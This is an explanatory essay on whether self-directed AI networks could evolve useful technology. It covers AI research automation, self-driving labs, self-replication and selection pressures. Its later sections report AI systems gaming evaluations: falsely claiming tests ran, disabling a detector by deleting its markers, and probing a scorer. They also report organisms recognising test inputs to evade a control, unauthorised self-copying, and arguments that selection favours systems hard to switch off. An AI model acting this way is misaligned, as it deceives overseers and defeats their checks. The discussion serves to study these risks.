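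A narrowing search makes this harder. Suppose every good program so far uses both method P and method Q, but only one of them causes the high scores. More tests of programs that use both can't show which one it is. Any final choice based on those tests will be wrong in at least one of two cases, the one where P is responsible or the one where Q is. If a wrong choice loses at least Δ points, the average loss is at least Δ/2 in one of those cases, however many of these tests the system runs. To find out which method matters, the system has to try P without Q, even though the result may score worse than its current best.

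Chen and colleagues built a system that does this. It asks a language model what distinguishes high-scoring programs from low-scoring ones, adds or removes those features, and reserves some tests for random exploration. When progress stalls, it looks for ideas that the top programs don't use. On eleven mathematical tasks with a limit of 200 programs each, it usually did better than earlier methods, and in the best case it needed only a fifth as many tests. Here too, people made the evaluator for each task. The improvement over earlier methods suggests that at least some plateaus come from how these systems search, not from the limits of the language model.

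Sometimes the software around a language model matters less than one would expect. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) used agents that write proofs a computer can check. The agents proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The full system also solved nine of the many open problems Erdős left, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent later solved the same nine at a higher cost. This comparison somewhat favours the simpler agent, because it was tried only on problems already known to be within reach. Even so, most of the ability here evidently came from the language model.

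Most attempts at harder problems still fail. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved about two of them (3%). Even that would have been remarkable a few years ago, and a larger budget might well raise the figure. In both studies, people stated the conjectures and wrote the proof checker, but nobody had to check the proofs by hand.

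### AI research done by AI

The language models in all these systems stayed the same while the programs around them changed. A network that could also make better models would not be limited by the ones it started with. AI companies are trying to automate model development, and they report rapid progress.

Anthropic says in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so they need independent confirmation. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since choosing which experiment to run can matter more than writing the code for it.

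OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

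In a small independent test, *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors evaluated both results and rejected them. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit Du and Chung's observation that agents in the Station were better at running experiments than at deciding which ones mattered.

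Even if AI did all the research, whether progress sped up would depend on how much each improvement accelerates research and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose an improvement makes research 30% faster, but the next takes 60% more work. The next will then take 1.6/1.3 ≈ 1.23 times as long, and progress will slow down unless somebody adds chips or people. If the improvement had made research 80% faster, the next would take 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89 times as long, and progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this loop of AI improvements speeding up AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

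In company research, people also decide what counts as a better model, through the benchmarks they choose and the results they accept.

### Yampolskiy's charge today

Much of this criticism no longer holds. Google says engineers once needed months to speed up the kind of code used to train Gemini, so AlphaEvolve's work on that code easily passes the one-hour test. Language models can also write substantial programs without starting from an earlier version, which meets Yampolskiy's definition of "from scratch". His definition allows existing libraries, and one could count a language model as an unusually large library.

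That reading overlooks how much the starting material has changed. A language model starts with methods learned from an enormous amount of human code, whereas AI Programmer had to produce a program that prints "hi" from almost nothing. The success of systems that start with human methods therefore gives hardly any reason to expect success from systems that start without them, and the criticism still applies to those.

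"Without human assistance" is the condition that matters most for a self-directed network. Yampolskiy left it vague, explaining it only in terms of how long a programmer or a team would work on the same problem. None of the successes here fully meets the condition in its ordinary sense. Some systems ran for days without intervention, but in every case people had supplied the problem and a way to judge the answers.

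Yampolskiy also predicted that scientists would leave evolutionary algorithms running forever if they kept producing non-trivial results. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds, the Station's open-ended runs after 300 turns, and Chen and colleagues' searches after 200 programs. Cost partly explains this, since two weeks of calls to a language model are expensive. Because the runs were so short, nobody yet knows whether such a system would still be inventing anything after a year.

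## Could the system develop physical devices as well as software?

To develop a new pump, a network with sensors would also need actuators, such as motors, valves, heaters and robot arms, to change things outside the computers. It would need material for each pump, energy to shape the material, and a rig that pushes water through the pump and measures the flow. Mistakes are also more serious than in text, because a wrong command in a laboratory can create a safety hazard (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

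### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

A computer can test some physical circuits almost as quickly as software by using a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections it can rewrite in a moment. It can try thousands of circuits on the same chip without using up any material. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used such a chip to evolve a circuit that tells two tones apart.

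The tones had frequencies of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second, and the circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logic function and pass signals to its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits of memory determined all the functions and connections. The circuit had no clock. Many people thought the task impossible because the cells responded within 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted 200,000 times as long.

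The experiment began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To test a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played each tone five times, half a second at a time and in random order. Apart from two correction factors, the score was proportional to

|average output during slow tone − average output during fast tone|.

Like the dial in the puzzle of the twenty switches, this score rose even for a slight improvement. In earlier attempts, Thompson had registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those attempts failed. He also had to choose the correction factors carefully. Without them, a plain connection from input to output earned a small score, and evolution couldn't improve on it.

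The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. At five seconds a test, the tests alone took

5,000 × 50 × 5 = 1,250,000 seconds ≈ 14.5 days.

Thompson reports two to three weeks for the whole experiment, during which he worked on another project.

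Only 32 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. An ordinary digital simulator leaves out both effects and treats every cell's output as a clean 0 or 1, so it could not have reproduced this circuit's behaviour. As with the circuits that picked up radio signals, evolution had used a physical effect that nobody had planned for.

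The circuit also depended on the conditions it evolved in. It worked over a range of about ten degrees but made small errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

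The experiment needed 250,000 tests. If each had used up 100 grams of plastic, the total would have been 25 tonnes.

### Robots in simulation and in hardware

Simulation avoids that waste. Karl Sims, in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), evolved simulated animals made of jointed blocks, along with the circuits that controlled them, and many could swim or walk. He warned that the creatures would evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics, as the hide-and-seek agents later did when they surfed on boxes. A design that depends on such an error fails in the real world. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap.

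Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack compared simulated robots with physical ones in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000). Their program evolved crawling robots from bars, motors and artificial neurons, and a 3D printer made the bodies of three of the most successful designs. People only had to insert the motors and load the control programs. One robot crawled about as far as the simulation had predicted, but the other two crawled less than half as far as predicted.

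Adding random error to a simulation can make designs evolved in it work better on real hardware. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation. The controllers worked best on the real robot when the simulation had about as much random error as the robot's own sensors and motors. With too little error, they could come to rely on exact readings that real sensors don't provide.

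Other researchers have evolved robots without a simulator. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a robot arm that glued motorised cubes together, filmed how far each assembly moved, and based the next generation on the best ones. In each of five experiments, it built ten generations of ten robots. The fastest robots in the last generation were on average more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first. Because the robots were tested physically, there was no reality gap, but each experiment tested only 100 robots, while Lipson and Pollack could simulate tens of thousands. People also had to supply the cubes, motors and glue.

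### One cycle in a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory connects robots and instruments to software that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, including possible battery materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

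A model trained on published recipes first suggested up to five sets of ingredients for each compound, based on how chemists had made similar ones, and a second model suggested a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, usually for four hours, and ground up the product. An instrument then measured how the powder scattered X-rays. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software could use it to estimate how much of each compound the sample contained. If the target compound made up half the sample or less, the software updated its record of which reactions had occurred and proposed another recipe.

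The update assumed that powders usually react two at a time. A-Lab recorded 88 such reactions during the run. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate products as an earlier one, the software could predict the rest and skip the test, which cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. The software also avoided intermediates that left little energy to drive the final reaction. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, a different route raised that energy from 8 to 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and increased the yield by about 70%.

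By the team's corrected count, A-Lab made 36 of the 57 compounds. It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. Recipes based on chemists' published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the updating procedure found recipes for the other six. A-Lab couldn't regrind a sample and heat it again at a higher temperature. When the researchers did this by hand, they obtained two more compounds.

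### Were the materials new?

The original paper claimed that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds, and two more with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. They found that A-Lab's software had misread most of the X-ray patterns, which a mixture of known compounds often explained better.

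Another problem was that the predictions ignored disorder. Two metals in a crystal can each occupy their own regularly arranged positions, or they can be scattered at random over the same positions. Random arrangements are hard to calculate, so the predictions included only regular ones. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which the same elements were scattered at random.

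In *Author Correction*, which Helix (2026) dates to January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. However, the corrected paper counts both regular and partly random versions of a compound as successes. The recheck therefore supports the claim that A-Lab can make a requested material, but it doesn't answer the objection about novelty.

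Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, according to Chemistry World. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. A network without people would need to analyse samples more accurately, because it might store a misidentified material in its archive and base later work on it. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether known materials explain a pattern before claiming a new material, and measuring a sample's composition by a second method. Software and robots could in principle do both.

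### Recent results and the work left to people

Self-driving laboratories do best when people have chosen the goal and the range of recipes to try. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS, a system at North Carolina State University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and made a family of lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Scientists had selected the ingredients and the property to improve.

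On a larger scale, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper ways of making protein without growing living cells. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best earlier method and produced 27% more protein per litre. R&D World puts the final cost at $422 a gram, after 36,000 experiments over six months. This is a clear practical improvement, but it was shown on only one protein, which laboratories use as a standard test.

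Human judgement can also speed up the search. *The convergent laboratory* reports that one team found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks instead of an estimated 60. It credits both the automation and a model that let chemists add their own knowledge.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software had more freedom to choose what to test. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the software derived 1,933 hypotheses about yeast from about 60,000 recorded facts, and robots then tested some of them. One hypothesis was that the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of concentrated sugar, but in the experiment lysine protected the yeast. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that people still prepared the stock solutions, moved some of the plates between machines,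 and checked the plans for safety.

People also had to find out why experiments failed. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a month-long search in which AI models proposed a new reaction and planned 384 experiments. The planned reaction didn't work, and chemists discovered that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the models had foreseen. After the chemists and models changed the recipe together, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, then six of seven in the final round.

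Even A-Lab, which can run overnight, stops when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still decide the direction of its research.

The most ambitious recent system sets up parts of its own laboratory. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal, photographs of the room and access to the equipment. The agents built a simulated copy of the laboratory, planned robot movements in it, and refined them on the real robots. When one experiment needed a holder for three glass vials, the system designed and printed one. A robot arm then took the holder from the printer, pressed it into place and later put a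 vial in it.

Movements through open space often worked in reality as they had in simulation. Gripping and inserting objects required accuracy to a millimetre or less, so small errors in the simulated copy mattered. The agents could make fine insertions only after the robot had a sensor for force and twisting. They also relied on instruments to report problems, but some instruments failed without an error message, so the agents couldn't tell success from failure. People approved plans, mixed stock solutions, helped determine how far a needle could descend into a vial, and intervened when agents kept disagreeing.

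### How long would it take?

Ten thousand generations take less than three hours at one second each, and about 27 years at one day each. The table applies the same calculation to the experiments above, assuming that the network tests every member of a generation at once.

| Length of one generation | Example | Time for 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A short program | 2.8 hours |
| 5 seconds | Thompson's circuit | 14 hours |
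| 6 minutes | An average PoLARIS experiment | 42 days |
| 4 hours | Heating a powder in A-Lab | 4.6 years |
| 20 hours | Growing yeast at Chalmers | 23 years |
| 1 day | A slower device test | 27 years |

Thompson had only one chip and tested his 50 circuits one after another, so each generation took over four minutes. With fifty chips, each generation would have taken five seconds, and testing for the whole experiment would have taken about seven hours. More chips would have allowed more circuits per generation but would not have saved further time, because each generation must last at least as long as one test.

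Testing more copies in each generation can still reduce the number of generations needed. In the puzzle of the twenty switches, one test a day takes about five months. If the network tests 1,000 altered copies every day and keeps the best, it needs four or five days, because the best copy often corrects two or three switches at once. But this takes a thousand times as many machines to finish roughly 35 times sooner, and each further machine would help less. The number of rounds is also hard to reduce when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as with A-Lab's follow-up recipes.

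Simulation can replace some physical tests. Bai and colleagues' system compared 10,000 combinations of equipment position and grip angle for a new workflow without moving any equipment. If each generation took a day to test physically and a simulator could handle 99 of every 100, then 10,000 generations would require only 100 days of physical testing. The savings depend on the simulator's accuracy. For liquids flowing through tubes, the agents first calibrated their model with real measurements. In twelve further tests lasting 5 to 10 minutes each, the model's predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds. But a new kind of device may depend on effects that nobody has measured yet, which a simulator could miss.

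Better proposals also save time. A-Lab tested about ten recipes for each compound it made, far fewer than one would expect to need with random mixtures. A network with an inherited start could use published recipes in the same way. A network with a blind start would have none, so the times in the table would be a much bigger obstacle.

### Making the machines that make things

The system that printed the vial holder used a printer, plastic and robot arms that people had supplied. To become independent of human industry, a network would have to make all of these, as well as its own computers.

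In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of those three parts. The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the description. Then it has the copier duplicate the description without interpreting it, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it directly. If an error in the copied description changes the next machine but leaves it able to reproduce, later generations inherit the change, so such machines could evolve.

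Von Neumann imagined his machine in a store of ready-made parts. NASA's 1980 summer study also considered how to make the parts, which is harder. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposes sending a 100-ton "seed" factory to the Moon, where it would use sunlight and lunar soil to build a copy of itself in about a year. A system has complete closure if it can make every part it needs, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. The report cites earlier estimates of 90 to 96% closure for manufacturing in space. Earth would have to supply the rest, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which the report calls "vitamin parts".

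If each 100-ton factory could make 95% of its copy by weight, the other 5 tons would have to come from Earth. Starting with one factory, if the number doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and the 1,023 new ones would have required 5,115 tons of imports. If deliveries stopped, copying would stop once the stored imports ran out. Measuring by weight also understates the difficulty of doing without imports, because chips weigh very little but are among the hardest things to make.

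Chip production starts with extremely pure silicon. Machines slice it into thin wafers, then repeatedly add layers of material, project patterns onto them with light, and etch parts of them away. An advanced chip requires hundreds of steps or more and typically takes about three months to make. At that rate, 10,000 generations of newly manufactured chips would take 2,500 years. The most advanced patterning machines, from the Dutch company ASML, each weigh about 180 tonnes, more than the entire lunar seed, and contain some 100,000 parts. A chip factory also needs many other machines and very pure chemicals.

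A network could use simpler chips. Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made one with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage in 2021, though he used ready-made wafers and second-hand equipment. The most advanced AI chips have more than 100 billion transistors, about 80 million times as many. Simple self-copying programs could run on much more basic hardware than today's, but large language models could not, so a network that started with inherited language models would depend more heavily on the chip industry.

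However, a network doesn't need complete closure to invent devices. People could deliver standard chips and motors as upkeep, just as they could replace dead disks, without telling the network what to make from them. But every motor contains human inventions, so a network with a blind start that received motors would no longer be inventing entirely from scratch.

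## Would what evolves be useful, or only good at spreading?

A network could have every machine and motor it needed and still produce little that people would call better technology. Selection favours variants that leave more copies. When people decide what to copy, useful variants often spread, because people tend to copy what works for them. But nothing guarantees this when programs copy themselves, and a less useful program can spread more widely by copying itself slightly faster.

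### A 5% advantage

Suppose a network holds equal numbers of two programs. The useful one spends some of its processor time predicting which disks will fail. The idle one makes no predictions and uses the time for copying, so it leaves 5% more copies in each generation. After 100 generations, the idle program outnumbers the useful one by

1.05^100 ≈ 131 to 1.

If the network has room for 10,000 programs, about 75 useful ones remain. After 200 generations, other programs outnumber useful ones by about 17,000 to 1, so probably no useful ones remain.

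Even starting as a single copy among 10,000 programs, the idle program would fill half the memory after about 189 generations. A single copy can easily die out by chance before then, but a 5% advantage gives it roughly a one-in-ten chance of surviving. About ten such mutations should therefore be enough for one to take over.

The effect is weaker if variants multiply more slowly as they become more common. Some chemical replicators do this, and *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* explains that the slowdown reduces competition and lets more kinds coexist. In the simplest model, growth is proportional to the square root of the number of copies, and a replicator that is 5% faster ends up only 1.05² ≈ 1.10 times as common as its rival. Programs don't slow down like this by themselves, but a designer could get a similar result by capping the number of copies of each kind,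 much as the Core War experiment kept only one warrior in each grid square.

Fast copying can also destroy what the copiers depend on. *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* models transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within an organism's genome. With fixed copying rates, their number stabilized. When the rates could evolve and each transposon copied only itself, faster transposons kept replacing slower ones until the host population died out.

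### Rewarding usefulness, or the look of it

An evaluator could protect the useful program from the idle one by rewarding it. Suppose any program that appears to predict disk failures gets 10% more copies. The useful program then multiplies by 1.10 per generation, and the idle one by 1.05. But a fake could report every disk as healthy without checking. Most disks are healthy on most days, so its reports would look accurate. It would get the reward and also save the processor time, so it would multiply by 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155 per generation. After 100 generations it would outnumber the useful program by 131 to 1, as the idle program did without the reward.

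Now suppose the evaluator detects a fraction d of the fakes and gives those no reward. Fakes leave fewer copies than the useful program only if

1.05 × [1 + 0.10 × (1 − d)] < 1.10,

which means that the evaluator has to detect more than 52% of them. If the reward is 50% instead of 10%, detecting about one in seven is enough, because a fake then loses more by failing the check. However, the fakes that are hardest to detect leave the most copies, so d will tend to fall as they evolve.

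### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, applies this kind of reasoning to present-day AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their conditions for evolution are multiplication, variation, inheritance and selection. An AI system doesn't have to copy itself to multiply in this sense. It also multiplies when people reuse, adjust or merge it because it performs well, as The Brighter Side of News explains in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

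In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the standard and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. One example is AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and variants spread if they survive, seize resources or evade restrictions. Müller and colleagues argue that this reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, citing Tierra's parasites as one example.

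A self-directed network with a blind start belongs to the ecosystem scenario by definition. If people wrote the network's score beforehand, it falls between that scenario and the one in which people do the breeding, because they choose what to select for at the start and then don't intervene.

Breeders may lose control too. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with farm animals, whose breeders selected for traits that don't help an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive its testers. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. Ability alone therefore needn't lead a system to try to escape, but chess programs can act only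 on a chessboard, so they are limited evidence about agents with network access.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people who breed complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure.

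According to The Brighter Side of News, the original paper says that known agents can't fully replicate themselves and that people still maintain them. The July reply cites newer experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. That scenario would also require the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

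### Why selfish traits might spread

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces could be enough for natural selection to shape AI. AI systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. He expects this to produce selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

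For example, he compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. The company is much more likely to switch off the first. If many companies do the same, most surviving systems will be hard to switch off, even though nobody chose them for that. Similarly, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it may earn more for its owner.

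Hendrycks also uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer had an advantage because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. It declined after it became slow and worked badly with newer websites, and people moved to browsers such as Chrome. So a technology can stay widespread for a while when more useful ones exist. In this case, the more useful browsers eventually spread, but that depended on users being able to switch.

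### Three objections

The most direct objection is that people still choose what to copy. Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich raised this objection in 2025 in *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AI development to domestication. Customers, companies and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems. Boudry adds that one selfish type is less likely to take over when many independent breeders select for different traits, as dog breeders do. He also notes that people set the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues presented as a step towards open-ended evolution.

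Müller and colleagues reply that a company may select for docility, but a platform that later uses the company's system may select for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry counts this as breeding too, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could. He is right about who bears the responsibility, but his example also shows that deliberate human choice can produce something bad for its users. Boudry's objection also doesn't apply to a self-directed network, where people make no such choices. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

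Another objection is that designed variation isn't blind, and *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Language models make useful variants more common, but they don't change which variants leave the most copies. If one proposal in a thousand speeds up copying by 5% because it drops some useful work, and a tenth of those survive their first generations, it takes about 10,000 proposals on average to produce one that spreads. Designed variation can also make harmful traits spread faster, since an AI system can pass on what it has learned instead of relying on a lucky mutation. Foresight keeps programs useful only if it also guides which ones the network retains. Language-model agents could make that choice, as breeders do, but if their own survival depended on which programs they kept, selection would act on their judgement too.

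The remaining objection is that selection can favour cooperation. Biologists express one way this happens in Hamilton's rule, which states that a helpful trait spreads if

relatedness × benefit > cost.

Relatedness is 1 between identical copies and 0 between individuals no more alike than average. Suppose a program that shares a tool leaves one fewer copy of itself but lets a neighbour leave three more. Such sharing spreads if their relatedness is above 1/3. Programs that put their offspring on their own machine live mostly among relatives, which should help sharing spread, although competition between relatives for the same memory can cancel some or all of the benefit.

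Hendrycks agrees that AI systems might cooperate with one another. He doubts that they would cooperate with people, who aren't related to them and might eventually have little to offer in return. Cooperation could therefore produce tools that help the network's programs but not necessarily people.

### High scores for the wrong result

Evolving programs have often met a standard without doing what its designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs surprised them this way. In one case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting routine and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The evolved routine returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One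 program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and others.

Researchers can fix mistakes like these once they notice them. The sorting test, for example, could also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A problem in Avida, described in the same collection, was harder to fix. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying until the test was over.

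Ofria then made the inputs random. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main population and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. The case supports a warning from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for ways around it.

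Systems that don't evolve can also game a score. Hendrycks describes a boat-racing agent that learned to circle the same three targets instead of finishing the course. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but it scored more points than agents that followed the course.

Zhang and colleagues reported a similar problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model sometimes reported running tests that it hadn't run. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to correct this, and detected false reports using markers that the software wrote whenever an agent actually used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to, which disabled the detector. The researchers discovered this by inspecting its code. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked a real company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,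 concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Who would supply the evaluators?

A useless program is less likely to score well if the evaluator measures the result people want instead of a sign of it. For the disk program, that means waiting to see which disks fail and heavily penalising missed failures. A program that labels every disk healthy would then score badly because it misses every failure, even though it is right about 99% of the disks if 1% fail.

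Even a real result can mislead if programs can influence it. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine, and later pushed children into the river to rescue them. A program that was given processor time for every fault it repaired could likewise get more by causing faults and then repairing them. It would be safer to reward a fall in the total number of faults, and to run the evaluator on machines that the evolving programs can't alter.

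The network could also reward a program whenever another program uses it, but two useless programs could then earn rewards by repeatedly calling each other. Some of the reward has to depend on meeting a need outside the programs that call each other, just as every chain of uses in Arthur and Polak's model had to end in a need on their list.

The physical environment could create a few such needs without any people. If a machine overheats and fails, and everything on it is lost, programs that control the fans well are more likely to survive. But they also protect the idle programs on the same machine, which copy themselves faster. Good fan control would last only if overheating removed machines full of idle programs faster than idle programs took over other machines.

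Machines need cooling but not vaccines or comfortable shoes, so people would have to supply the standard for judging technology that only people need. They could write an evaluator before the start, or let the network derive one from recorded human knowledge, and the network would still be self-directed. But then nobody could repair the evaluator once programs evolved a way around it, and Ofria had to change his more than once. If people repaired it during the run, or used the network's products and discarded the bad ones, they would be helping to choose what succeeds.

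Proposals for controlling evolvable AI also conflict with self-direction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, produce variants, undergo selection and act on its surroundings. A self-directed network would do most of these things by design, and the physical version would do all of them. Rana and Singh would also forbid systems to deploy themselves without supervision, which would rule out such a network on the open internet.

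Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and models. The network could still run by itself, and people could later use the records to trace a widespread program's lineage and test whether it did its job better than its ancestors or was only better at being copied.
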